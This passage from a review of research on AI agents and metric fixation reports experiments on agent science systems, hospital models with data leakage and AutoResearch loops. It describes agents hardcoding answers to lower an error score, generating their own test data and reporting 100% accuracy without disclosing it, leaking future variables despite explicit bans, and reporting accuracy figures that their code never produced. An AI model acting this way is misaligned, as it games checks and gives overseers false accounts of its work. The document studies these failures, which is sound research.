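| Biology | Propose a new one | 0.76 | 0.69 |

New hypotheses from different companies' models were almost as similar to one another as repeated attempts by one model. Bisht and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. In materials science, ten new hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, while ten from ten different models scored only 3.6. In biology, the corresponding scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

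These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar different ideas normally score. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined the earlier study from which Bisht and colleagues took their method. Using the same model to represent meaning, they found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The similarities between providers, 0.64 and 0.69, are lower. The prompts were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but hypotheses could plausibly reach 0.64 just by sharing a topic and a format. The Vendi score has the same weakness because it is calculated from the same similarities.

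No scientists did the tasks for comparison, and the instructions might have led human readers to similar ideas too, because they asked for one sentence based on a gap that the paper had identified. Schaeffer and colleagues found some real convergence in the earlier study's data, and the finance experiment found that an agent varied less than human teams. But Bao and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering explored a wider range of hypotheses than other models. The hivemind experiment therefore gives weak evidence about how much models agree, and it can't show that preference training causes any agreement, because it included no base models.

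### Who chose the target?

Bisht and colleagues describe the decision to optimise conductivity as "a human choice the system simply inherits". If so, the battery example isn't evidence that agents pick such targets themselves, and the people who assigned the metric share the blame if the material is useless. An agent with good judgement might still object to the target.

People can also adopt a metric from an agent. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that randomly assigned agents an outcome measure to favour. In it, 92% of the expert analysts working with these agents chose the measure their agent favoured. A metric that a paper presents as the scientists' choice may therefore have started as an agent's suggestion.

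### Models that mention a flaw but don't fix it

A language model may have learned a number's limits and still fail to act on them. Zhang and Coston tested this with problems such as one faced by child-welfare hotlines, whose staff decide which reports to investigate. Staff need to know a child's risk if nobody steps in, but the records include families who received help after an investigation, and that help may have lowered the risk. A predictive model trained on all the records can predict the recorded outcomes accurately and still rate children who need help as low-risk. One remedy is to train it only on cases that staff did not investigate, provided the records include what led staff to investigate the others.

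Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write code for this problem and for similar ones in healthcare and job training. Each test was a single request, and the model could not run its code and revise it. The table gives the results for the five newest models when the prompt contained no hint.

| Setting | Code dealt with the problem | Explanation mentioned it, but code did not fix it |
|---|---|---|
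| Child welfare | 23% | 57% |
| Healthcare | 2% | 40% |
| Job training | 78% | 14% |

When the prompt explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and how people would use the predictions, these models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses. The prompt did not name a statistical method, so the models must already have had the knowledge to choose one. The six older models succeeded only 51% to 57% of the time with the same explanation, and some may have lacked that knowledge.

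Some of the newer models' failures do not look like fixation. The prompt without a hint asked the models to predict the recorded outcome. Of the 86 child-welfare responses that mentioned the problem but left it in the code, 63 also warned that the code did not estimate risk without intervention, so they followed the instruction and disclosed its weakness.

The good results on job training suggest that repetition in the literature can also help. Researchers have studied the job training dataset for decades, with close attention to this problem, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models learned from the resulting papers.

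Simpler tasks show a similar gap between knowledge and action. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had a small, older model calculate which of several options was best to try next. The model's reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but it often chose a different option. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving around simple grid worlds described in text. The agents' reports and internal states often contained the relevant information even when their moves did not reflect it.

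Telling an agent how people will use its result may therefore be enough to make it apply what it already knows about a well-documented flaw. That would not work for the problems in battery research that nobody has written down, because the agent would have nothing to recall.

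## Controlled tests of how agents choose and use metrics

To test whether an agent prefers a well-known metric, researchers have to offer it a choice and record what it picks. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) came closest to this test, using two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. But the researchers made up both metrics they offered, so their results show how these systems choose when neither metric is well known. Other researchers assigned agents a familiar metric, AUROC, and watched what the agents did to raise it.

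### An invented task

An agent may score well on a public dataset because its base model memorised the data during training, so Luo and colleagues invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" or "the fourth symbol is red". The correct label for a row is "accept" if it meets all of them and "reject" otherwise. The agent has to build a model that learns the rule from labelled examples, and then write a paper about it.

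Luo and colleagues controlled the data, so they could change one thing at a time. They looked for four faults: picking easy benchmarks (datasets used to compare methods), data leakage, misuse of metrics, and reporting only the attempt that did best on the test data.

### Choosing between two unknown metrics

For the test of metrics, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two new versions of accuracy. In shape-weighted accuracy, a row counts for more if it contains more different shapes:

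shape-weighted accuracy = (distinct shapes per row, summed over correctly classified rows) / (distinct shapes per row, summed over all rows).

Suppose a model is right on a row with four shapes and wrong on a row with one. Its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but its shape-weighted accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. Colour-weighted accuracy works the same way with colours. Neither weighted score is a better measure of success at the task.

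Luo and colleagues then used label noise to make the two metrics diverge. In some runs they flipped the labels of 30% of the test rows that had all four shapes, which lowered shape-weighted accuracy more. In others they did the same to rows with all four colours. With shape noise, a simple baseline model scored 68.0% on the shape-weighted metric and 71.5% on the colour-weighted one. With colour noise, it scored 66.6% and 61.6%. An agent that chose the metric with the higher score would report the colour-weighted one in the first case and the shape-weighted one in the second.

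The table shows what the systems reported in ten runs of each combination. Neither system ever reported the colour-weighted metric alone.

| System | Metric listed first | Noise | Shape-weighted only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Shape | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Colour | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Shape | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Colour | 3 | 7 | 0 |
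| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Shape | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Colour | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Shape | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Colour | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system misused metrics to make its results look better. When the prompt listed the shape-weighted metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which that metric gave the lower score. According to the traces, the system chose the metric while planning, before it had any results to compare.

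The choices were arbitrary, but Agent Laboratory's weren't random, since random choices would be very unlikely to give the same answer 20 times in a row. The order of the list had a large effect, but something else about the task must also have favoured the shape-weighted metric, because putting the colour-weighted one first usually led the system to report both.

The AI Scientist v2 ignored both metrics in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted the F1 score, the training loss or a measure of its own. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are right, is one of the best-known metrics in machine learning. Luo and colleagues don't report how many of the 16 runs used it. If most did, that would be fairly good evidence that an agent falls back on a familiar metric when it meets an unfamiliar one.

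The agents in these 80 runs chose their metrics, though only from a short menu. That menu did not include a well-known metric, so the runs could not have shown agents chasing a field's best-known number. Researchers could adapt the design to test this by replacing one of the invented metrics with ordinary accuracy and making one label rare, so that the best-known metric would also be the worse choice.

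### Benchmarks with high scores

Luo and colleagues invented the benchmarks for a similar reason. With public ones, they couldn't have told whether a system picked a dataset because it was easy or because it was popular. They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave each a meaningless five-letter name and shuffled the list for every run. They put a "best known score" beside each name, with higher scores for the easier datasets. The systems had to pick four datasets.

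Agent Laboratory's choice of datasets had nothing to do with their difficulty. It chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. When Luo and colleagues removed the scores, it still took the first four 79.6% of the time.

The AI Scientist v2 did respond to the scores. Without them, 18.0% of its benchmark choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, close to the 20% expected by chance. With the scores visible, the share rose to 47.1%. Only about a third of its research plans named any benchmarks, so these figures describe a minority of its runs. The shift toward easier benchmarks is closer to chasing a number than anything in the test of metrics. It doesn't look like a plan to impress readers, however, because a high best score leaves a new method little room to improve.

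### Test scores that were too good

Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to catch leakage. A model that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, because it would disagree with every flipped label. A system could score higher only by learning the flipped labels or by testing on different data.

The revised paper reports 20 runs of each system, with no training on the test data found in any of them. FAR.AI's summary of Kasirzadeh's 2025 talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, claims that the systems do train on test data, but these results contradict it.

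The systems had changed the data instead. Agent Laboratory beat the ceiling once, by one point, after testing on only part of the dataset. In another run, it generated its own data. The AI Scientist v2 used part of the data or made its own in five runs, and reported 100% accuracy in three of them. Some of the finished papers didn't mention the change.

The prompt had described the ceiling as the best known score. A researcher who got 100% on a problem where nobody had passed 80% would normally suspect a mistake before writing up the result. That suspicion doesn't require knowledge of a particular field, so a briefing on domain background might not have helped.

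Selective reporting was the clearest fault. Both systems produce several attempts at a project and use a scoring step to pick the best. Luo and colleagues took sets of five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores, so that the best attempt in training and validation had the worst test score. A sound scoring step would not use the test scores, so its pick would stay the same.

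| Attempt picked, in 200 trials | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The scoring step's preference is understandable, because a high validation score with a low test score can be a sign of overfitting. But once a system uses test scores to choose between attempts, the winner's test score is no longer a fair estimate of how it would do on new data. The systems' developers share the blame, because they built scaffolds that show test scores to the scoring step. They could remove the problem by hiding those scores from it.

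All these results come from old systems. Luo and colleagues ran The AI Scientist v2 with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, writing its code. The system also did badly against newer systems in *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a set of medical modelling tasks, where it produced all 12 invalid submissions, mostly because its output had the wrong columns or rows. Some of its odd choices of metric may therefore come from general unreliability, and researchers would need to repeat the experiment with current models to find out.

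### Auditing the logs

Very few of these faults would be visible to someone who read only the finished paper. Luo and colleagues tested this by asking another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each fault in 200 projects. Half of the projects contained the fault, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
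|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with any paper an agent has written. The auditor was much more accurate with the logs and code, catching 78% of the faulty projects, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 papers in 1,000 had a fault, it would flag about 78 of them and 270 sound papers, so only 22% of its alarms would be right.

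The faults in the test may also have been easier to find than natural ones. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. An arbitrary choice between two valid metrics doesn't break any rule an auditor could check. Zhang and Coston cite work in which changing an agent's base model or assigned persona shifted its conclusions, even among analyses that had passed an audit of their methods.

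How a system keeps its records also affects how well its work can be audited. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research agent that saves its work at checkpoints and records where each result came from. Separate audit agents searched those records for errors, leaked test data and forbidden downloads. They were less accurate on the records of two other systems, one of which had left its logs, code and figures in a single unstructured folder.

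Logs can also make an agent's conclusions look worse than they were. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts audited reports by 11 agents that had reached points where they should have held back because the evidence was invalid. The experts estimated that the agents acted on the invalid evidence in their reports 47% of the time, with an interval of 31% to 61%. But in 15 of the 32 cases where the agent's execution had gone wrong at such a point, the report was unharmed because the agent left out the invalid number or used an acceptable substitute. An auditor therefore needs both the logs and the report.

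*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes a way to address falsely optimistic conclusions, which agents can reach and users have trouble detecting. A user makes reasonable changes to the data and runs the agent again to see whether it can reliably tell a real pattern from noise. This check doesn't depend on reading the logs.

### Predicting deaths with information from the future

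*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) distinguishes three problems that people call leakage: an agent may build a model that has been exposed to its test data, the agent may have access to a task's winning solution, or the agent's base model may have been trained on the task. Inventing a task, as Luo and colleagues did, guards against the last two. The models that agents build can still be exposed to test data, as many models built by human researchers are.

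*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by having them build models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The data came from 430,731 admissions to one hospital, 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, and a synthetic dataset in which the researchers knew where every fault was. The agents were assigned AUROC as their metric, but they chose which variables to use and how to evaluate the result.

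A model like this is meant to make predictions when the patient is admitted or, in the single-hospital data, 24 hours later. The records also contain information that nobody has by then, such as procedures, later complications and length of stay. These variables are good predictors because they partly reflect how the patient's illness turned out. Length of stay is an especially clear leak because it is known only once the patient has gone home or died, which is too late for a warning.

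Bao and colleagues wrote automatic checks for five aspects of validity:

- Every variable must be available at the time of prediction, and no patient may appear in both the training and the test data.
- The predicted risks must match the observed death rates.
- The agent must evaluate the model at each hospital as well as on the pooled data.
- The agent must have a suitable policy for patients whose diagnosis codes were absent from the training data, such as referring them to a doctor.
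- Acting on the predictions must do more good than treating everyone or treating no one, when doctors intervene at any predicted risk from 2% to 10%.

A model that fails the first check counts as invalid, whatever else it gets right. The checks are based on published guidelines, but independent experts have not yet confirmed that they agree with the checks about which models are valid.

A model can have a good AUROC and still fail these checks. In the Chinese data, one model had a pooled AUROC of 0.925, but only 0.866 at the hospital where it performed worst. In the synthetic data, a model with an AUROC of 0.76 flagged so many patients that, at some thresholds, doctors would have done better to ignore it.

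Leakage raises AUROC while making a model useless in practice. In the single-hospital data, it added 0.07 to AUROC and 0.38 to AUPRC, the metric many writers recommend for rare outcomes. Someone comparing models by AUROC would see a modest improvement and have little reason to suspect leakage.

AUPRC showed more clearly than AUROC how much the leak had inflated the results, but it was no better as a target for optimisation. Bao and colleagues tested both metrics with forward selection, a simple procedure that repeatedly adds whichever variable raises the score most. It chose every leaking variable in all ten runs with AUROC and in all ten with AUPRC. An agent that knew to replace the famous AUROC with AUPRC, the metric specialists prefer, would have made the same mistake.

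Forward selection contains no language model, so it can't misunderstand a metric or prefer a famous one. Leakage in an agent's work is therefore weak evidence that the agent did either. A language model should be able to do better than forward selection, since its training data probably includes many warnings about leakage and it can work out what "length of stay" means.

### One sentence about timing

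Language models often did no better. Bao and colleagues ran four small models on their own computers, with and without pressure to be accurate, and all eight combinations leaked. They then tested larger models under different instructions. The table shows how many of ten runs leaked.

| Instruction | DeepSeek-chat, August 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
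|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUROC | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, but predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a warning that a checker will look for leaks | 5 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

The September results are more useful because the models are newer and because Bao and colleagues no longer have the full traces from August. GPT-6 Astra leaked every time until a single sentence in the prompt specified when the prediction had to be made, and then it stopped. That sentence contained nothing about medicine or statistics. A plain-language explanation had a similar effect on the newer models that Zhang and Coston tested.

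Without that sentence, GPT-6 Astra may have failed because it didn't think about timing, which would be metric fixation, or because it took the instruction to maximise AUROC literally, since nobody had ruled out the later variables. Bao and colleagues call the leaks "reward hacking" but make no claim about intent, and they attribute the leaks in runs without the extra sentence to a badly specified objective. In nine runs, DeepSeek-chat kept leaking despite an explicit ban, which is much closer to reward hacking in the ordinary sense.

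Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak, with or without the reminder, but Bao and colleagues tested it only in a chat, not in the same automated set-up. Ten runs are also too few to show that a model never leaks, since zero leaks in ten runs is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%.

Another small experiment suggests that agents make some use of what variables mean. Bao and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, the same data with the variables' names changed. The model leaked in three of five runs with the original names, and in all five usable runs when the names were meaningless or misleading. Changing the names did not affect the deterministic procedure. If the difference is real, the original names sometimes helped the model recognize that a variable came too late, but not reliably.

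### Repairing the models

Bao and colleagues also fed the results of their checks back to the agent and let it revise its choices. When the feedback named the leaking variables, a DeepSeek agent removed them and went from passing half of the six checks, two of which concern leakage, to passing all of them. Its AUROC, the headline metric, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, even though the change turned an unusable model into one that could work at admission.

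This experiment doesn't test understanding, because the agent only had to follow instructions. In a more interesting version, Qwen2.5 14B was told the principle that a model may use only what is known at the time of prediction, and had to work out which variables violated it. It corrected its choices after one round of this feedback in all three runs. Asking it to try again without feedback never worked, nor did a warning alone.

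Three runs with one small model can't show that stating principles works in general. A simple program that removes any variable recorded too late fixed the same leak without a language model, so Bao and colleagues don't claim that the feedback loop was necessary. But the program needs a record of when each variable was recorded, and in many real datasets someone who knows the field would have to work that out.

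### How common are errors with metrics?

These experiments isolate causes, but they can't show how often agents make mistakes with metrics in ordinary work. *DSAEval* (2026) gives a rough idea. It tested 13 models on 641 data-science problems drawn from public notebooks and textbooks. Two other language models graded the results, and almost every run fell short of a perfect score. The graders mentioned a fault in training, validation or the use of metrics in 19.5% of 8,308 imperfect runs.

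| Domain | Imperfect runs | Fault in training, validation or metrics | Fault in understanding the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 356 | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| Data analysis | 4,673 | 19.2% | 44.6% |
| Language processing | 403 | 17.9% | 32.3% |
| Time series | 748 | 16.8% | 37.7% |
| Clustering | 234 | 16.2% | 32.9% |

The 19.5% is an upper limit on how often the graders saw a problem with metrics, because the category also includes models that an agent trained badly or never validated. Computer vision may have the highest rate because its problems involve more training of neural networks. The figures also don't separate metrics the agents were assigned from those they chose. In most domains, agents had more trouble with understanding the data than with training and evaluation, and in 52.1% of all imperfect runs they failed to do everything the problem required.

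Some agents in *DSAEval* also reported accuracy figures that their code never produced. These agents may know that a report should contain such a number, but they aren't pursuing it in any useful sense. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available.

*Argo-Bench* (2026) tested newer models on the kind of analysis that companies do, and found that many failing runs used sound methods to measure the wrong quantity. In one task, the agent had to work out whether each discount offer a business sent its customers paid off, separately for members and non-members. A member whose card is declined keeps the benefits for only seven days, but the contract stays on the books for weeks. In 24 failing runs, the agent used the contract's dates to decide who was a member. Seven of these runs got every other figure right to within a few dollars.

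Only Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest effort setting produced the correct table. In runs that passed, the agents tended to check a definition against a second source.

The people who set this task named the number they wanted, but the agent had to decide what it meant in that company's records. There was no famous metric to mislead the agent. It needed to know something about how the business worked, which the successful agents looked up.

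## Long runs in which an agent raises one assigned number

Engineers sometimes leave an agent running for hours or weeks to raise one assigned metric. These runs can show whether the agent notices when the metric stops measuring what people wanted. One agent in a twelve-week study at Amazon did not notice. Similar runs in wireless engineering and chemistry went better, largely because researchers had blocked the easy ways of raising the metric without improving anything.

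### The AutoResearch loop

Most of these runs follow the pattern of AutoResearch, Karpathy's script for improving a small language model. It needs three files: a training program that the agent can edit, an evaluation that it can't, and program.md, which contains instructions and a growing list of findings.

Before each change, the agent reads the instructions and the record of earlier attempts. If the change improves the score, the agent starts the next round from the new version; otherwise it goes back to the old one. Each experiment in Karpathy's setup takes five minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of changes without supervision.

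The loop keeps any change that improves the score, whether or not the change is a sound one. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran it on part of an app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran. The program had to work out from a rough automatic transcript which verses somebody had recited, and split the transcript by verse. The score added up errors, so lower was better. Over three runs each, OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.007 and Anthropic's Claude Code 0.078. This tenfold gap may overstate Codex's advantage, because its final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed directly into the code, many of them answers to individual recordings, while Claude Code's contained none.

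The first study's set-up made memorising easy, because Askarbekuly and colleagues scored each program on the same recordings the agent was working on, and the error report showed the right answer beside each mistake. For a second study, they kept back 107 of the 258 recordings for a final test, removed the answers from the report, told both agents about the hidden recordings and isolated the runs from one another. Codex then stopped writing answers into its programs. On the hidden recordings, its programs identified and split verses better than Claude Code's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121.

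Codex could therefore write a program that worked on new recordings, but it had memorised answers when memorising improved its score. The instructions did not forbid this. Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes at once, so nobody can tell which of the changes stopped the memorising.

### Books with nothing to sit beside

Amazon's book-sorting agent exploited a weakness in the metric itself. The program it was tuning gives each book a short sequence of codes. Books that share the first code form a broad group, and those that also share the second form a smaller group inside it. Chandran and colleagues assigned the agent a metric called weighted coherence:

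weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3.

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities of books that share a group at the first, second and third levels. The top level has the most weight because it best reflects the groups customers could browse.

Splitting groups tends to raise this score. Suppose there are two cookbooks and two thrillers. Books on the same subject have a similarity of 0.9, and a cookbook and a thriller have a similarity of 0.1. If all four books are in one group, the score is the average over the six pairs, which is 0.37. Grouping them by subject raises the score to 0.9 and would help a customer. Giving each book its own group raises the score to 1, if a book counts as perfectly similar to itself, but the customer then has nothing to browse.

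The agent shrank its deeper groups to single books by enlarging the codebook, the list of codes the program can use. After the engineers stepped in, the results had to meet three criteria: weighted coherence, genre purity and median group size. Across 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three at once.

| Stage | What changed | Best weighted coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Random grouping | Nothing tuned | 0.26 |
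| Before the agent | Engineers tuned the program by hand for two or three days | 0.348 |
| Phase 1 | The agent searched for a better design | 0.691 |
| Phase 2 | Engineers used more data and added genre purity | 0.692 |
| Phase 3 | Engineers switched to data on the books' content alone | 0.633 |
| Phase 4 | Engineers combined content with customers' behaviour | 0.735 |

The final score was 2.1 times the hand-tuned one, but this may overstate the improvement. The changes behind the jump in phase 1 included larger codebooks, which raise coherence almost automatically. The score fell in phase 3, when the genre requirement stopped the agent from using larger codebooks to recover lost coherence. Chandran and colleagues had not yet tested whether higher coherence helped customers.

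To limit gaming, the engineers showed the agent several metrics, explained in program.md why each one mattered, and had a person check the results between runs. This helped, but the agent still never questioned its assigned metric. The explanations gave it some domain background, so the result counts slightly against the idea that background is enough.

It is only weak evidence, because no agent worked without the explanations for comparison. The agent also didn't reliably follow what it read. The file included a warning that training for 100 passes through the data had failed and should not be tried again, but the agent tried it at least six times.

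### Could the agent have objected?

Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that the agent accepted the metric partly "by design", since it could change the program but not the evaluation. The restriction was sensible, because an agent that can edit its own test can raise its score by making the test easier. But it means the study can't show what the agent would have done with more authority. The agent could still have pointed out in its research log that the groups had become useless, and Chandran and colleagues don't report that it did.

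Agents in other runs did consider more than their scores. Both agents in the Quran study independently flagged the same training example as probably mislabelled and declined to fit it. Human reviewers later agreed and corrected the label.

Amazon's other agent, which was working on the recommendations themselves, found that about 83% of the catalogue could never be recommended because those books had no purchase data to place them by. While working on something else, the agent designed a way to place them using their text, which increased coverage 5.8 times. Nobody had asked for this, and it did not raise the assigned metric. The agent spotted the gap because its instructions included statistics about the data. A similar report on the number of single-book groups might have helped the first agent, though Chandran and colleagues did not test this.

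Some systems are explicitly allowed to revise their goals. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, built one called SAGA, in which agents examine each batch of results and propose new objectives for a separate optimiser. They compared it with the same optimiser working on fixed objectives. In antibiotic design, the fixed version raised predicted activity against bacteria at the expense of drug likeness, a measure of how closely a molecule resembles usable drugs. SAGA detected this trade-off and added objectives for drug likeness and for how well a molecule survives in the body. In magnet design, the fixed version again did well on its initial targets but produced unstable materials.

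The gains in the antibiotic task were mostly in computer predictions. When Du and colleagues made and tested 28 of SAGA's molecules, four strongly inhibited bacterial growth when combined with a compound that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane, and only one of the four had little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. SAGA shows that agents can suggest useful extra metrics when assigned to, but not that they would do so unprompted.

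In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026), another Amazon team, had agents improve a 30-billion-parameter language model for a public reasoning competition. The agents could measure progress with an internal test and the competition's leaderboard. In the third round, the internal score jumped from 0.84 to 0.93, while the leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. In response, the system changed its search policy to allow a lower internal score if the leaderboard score improved. In the next round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

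The system applied its fixed rules to new results, although Shi and colleagues call this a discovery. Under those rules, the leaderboard was already authoritative and a gap between the scores was already a warning. The system did this in a single campaign that nobody has repeated. Applying such rules would still have been an improvement on the book-sorting agent, which had several metrics but no rule for when to distrust the main one.

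The book-sorting agent may also have faced an impossible task. Chandran and colleagues conclude from the 15 runs that the trade-off between the three criteria was "structural". If they are right, no agent could have met all three. Yet they use the result, zero successes in 15 runs, to measure how often metric fixation occurred. It would be a better measure of how hard the targets were. The main evidence for fixation would then be the episode with the codebook.

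Repeated failure doesn't prove that the targets were incompatible, since the agent searched only the designs it was allowed to build. The engineers eventually worked around the problem by adding a processing step outside the program. An agent with better judgement might have told them early that the targets conflicted.

### When an average prefers the worse model

A score can also mislead when it averages over cases that matter separately. Suppose a model makes predictions for ten regions, and a change improves its score by 0.01 in nine of them but lowers it by 0.08 in the tenth. The average rises by (9 × 0.01 − 0.08) / 10 = 0.001, so the loop would keep the change, even if good predictions mattered most in the tenth region.

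In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) call it an inversion when the average ranks one candidate first but the evidence from the separate parts favours another. They argue that inversions are especially likely when a model is already good, because differences in the average may then be no larger than random noise while differences within particular regions are still large. Leakage also raised AUROC while making hospital models useless. But a leaking model is invalid everywhere, while an inversion can involve a legitimate model that fails in one place.

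One demonstration of the problem used a computer model of the world's vegetation, which predicts how much land will burn. The original model predicted too much fire in several regions that seldom burn. An agent running on GPT-5.5 had to find a better formula using inputs such as dryness, rainfall, temperature and plant growth. It could not write special rules for named regions or use latitude and longitude. An obvious fix is to reduce the predicted fire under certain conditions, but this can also remove real fires from the predictions for boreal forests, the northern forests of countries such as Canada and Russia.

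Srinivasan and Paragiri compared three conditions. The first used detailed instructions that already required regional checks. The second added a paragraph encouraging the agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields. In the third, a separate program monitored the agent and sent summaries of its results to another copy of GPT-5.5 for review. The program could reject the agent's choice or make the agent continue after it had stopped.

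In the clearest run with a reviewer, the agent produced two serious candidates:

| Formula | Global score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The global scores differ by 0.0007, which is within the noise. The reviewer rejected the aggressive formula because it lowered the scores of two boreal regions by about 0.10 and 0.07, while the gentler one lowered them by only about 0.006 and 0.003.

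The extra paragraph made the agent combine mechanisms sooner, but the agent still stopped after one shallow pass and its best results were no better. Srinivasan and Paragiri take this as a reason to move the decision outside the agent. However, the paragraph was about where to find ideas and didn't explain that boreal forests burn or that the global score could hide losses there, so its failure is weak evidence about whether relevant background would work. In the hospital experiments, one relevant sentence about timing stopped GPT-6 Astra from leaking.

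The reviewer used the same base model as the agent, so its better decision can't have come from a model that knew more about fire. The reviewer's job was to judge the evidence, while the agent's was to find a higher score. The reviewer may also have had better evidence, because the agent never saw the regional groupings used in the analysis. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give both the same regional results.

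All of this evidence comes from one clean run. Srinivasan and Paragiri saw the same pattern in other runs, but some of those did not finish in a way their system could certify, and they don't estimate how often a reviewer changes the outcome. They also chose a task in which an inversion was likely. The allowed inputs left out lightning, wind and fires started by people, so it may be that no formula could have fixed the low-fire regions without making results worse elsewhere.

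An easier precaution is to report the parts of a score as well as the total. In the second Quran study, the test set had only two recordings that were not recitations, and mistaking either for a recitation added 0.5 to the error. One Codex run made this mistake, which raised Codex's average total error to 0.251, about twice Claude Code's 0.121, even though Codex was better at identifying and splitting verses. Anyone choosing an agent for those two tasks from the totals alone would have picked the wrong one. Anyone who cared most about rejecting ordinary speech would have wanted more than two recordings to judge by.

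### Two loops that did better

In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control*, Khan, Bin Sediq and colleagues (2026) had an agent design a model that sets the power levels of transmitters in a mobile network. Raising a transmitter's power helps the users it serves but interferes with users in neighbouring areas. The agent had to maximise the combined data rate of the worst-served users, such as the slowest 10%, whose losses an average over all users would hide.

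The best existing method solves each case slowly and separately. Khan and colleagues compared models on 17 combinations of network size and share of slow users. For each combination, they divided the model's result by the result with every transmitter at full power, so that combinations with naturally large values would not dominate, and then averaged the 17 ratios. Full power therefore scores 1, and the best existing method scored 1.485. After 81 experiments in 26 hours, the agent's model scored 1.4775. It processed the whole benchmark in 2.5 seconds, while the existing method took 1,583 seconds on the same machine.

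This was one successful campaign in a simulator. A colleague who used similar instructions got a different design and a lower score. Khan and colleagues had also learned from an earlier campaign, in which the agent tried 17 kinds of design once each and developed none of them further.

In chemistry, Tsypin, Deshchenya and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Optimizer*, asked agents to speed up molecular relaxation, the process of moving a simulated molecule's atoms until they settle into a low-energy arrangement. Each step requires a calculation of the forces on the atoms, known as a force call. In accurate simulations these calculations take most of the time. The agents started from Sella, an open-source program that needed the fewest force calls of the existing ones that Tsypin and colleagues tested. The main metric was

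cost = average over molecules of (new program's force calls ÷ Sella's force calls).

They ran the loop with three base models for 66 hours each. The table shows cost as a percentage of Sella's on molecules the agents had not used in the search.

| Base model | Candidates | Accepted | Cost on drug-like molecules | Cost on molecules surrounded by water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 108 | 37 | 73% | 40% |
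| GPT-6 Astra | 672 | 29 | 81% | 119% |
| Grok 4.6 | 900 | 44 | 99% | 240% |

Fable's program also needed only 40% to 77% as many force calls as Sella in a more accurate and computationally demanding kind of simulation, which the agent had never used during the search. The other two programs became slower than Sella when water surrounded the molecule, and Grok's failed to finish properly in 68 of 100 such cases. The search data contained pairs of molecules but nothing as complex as a molecule surrounded by water, so the agents could not see this problem in their scores.

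### What made those scores safer

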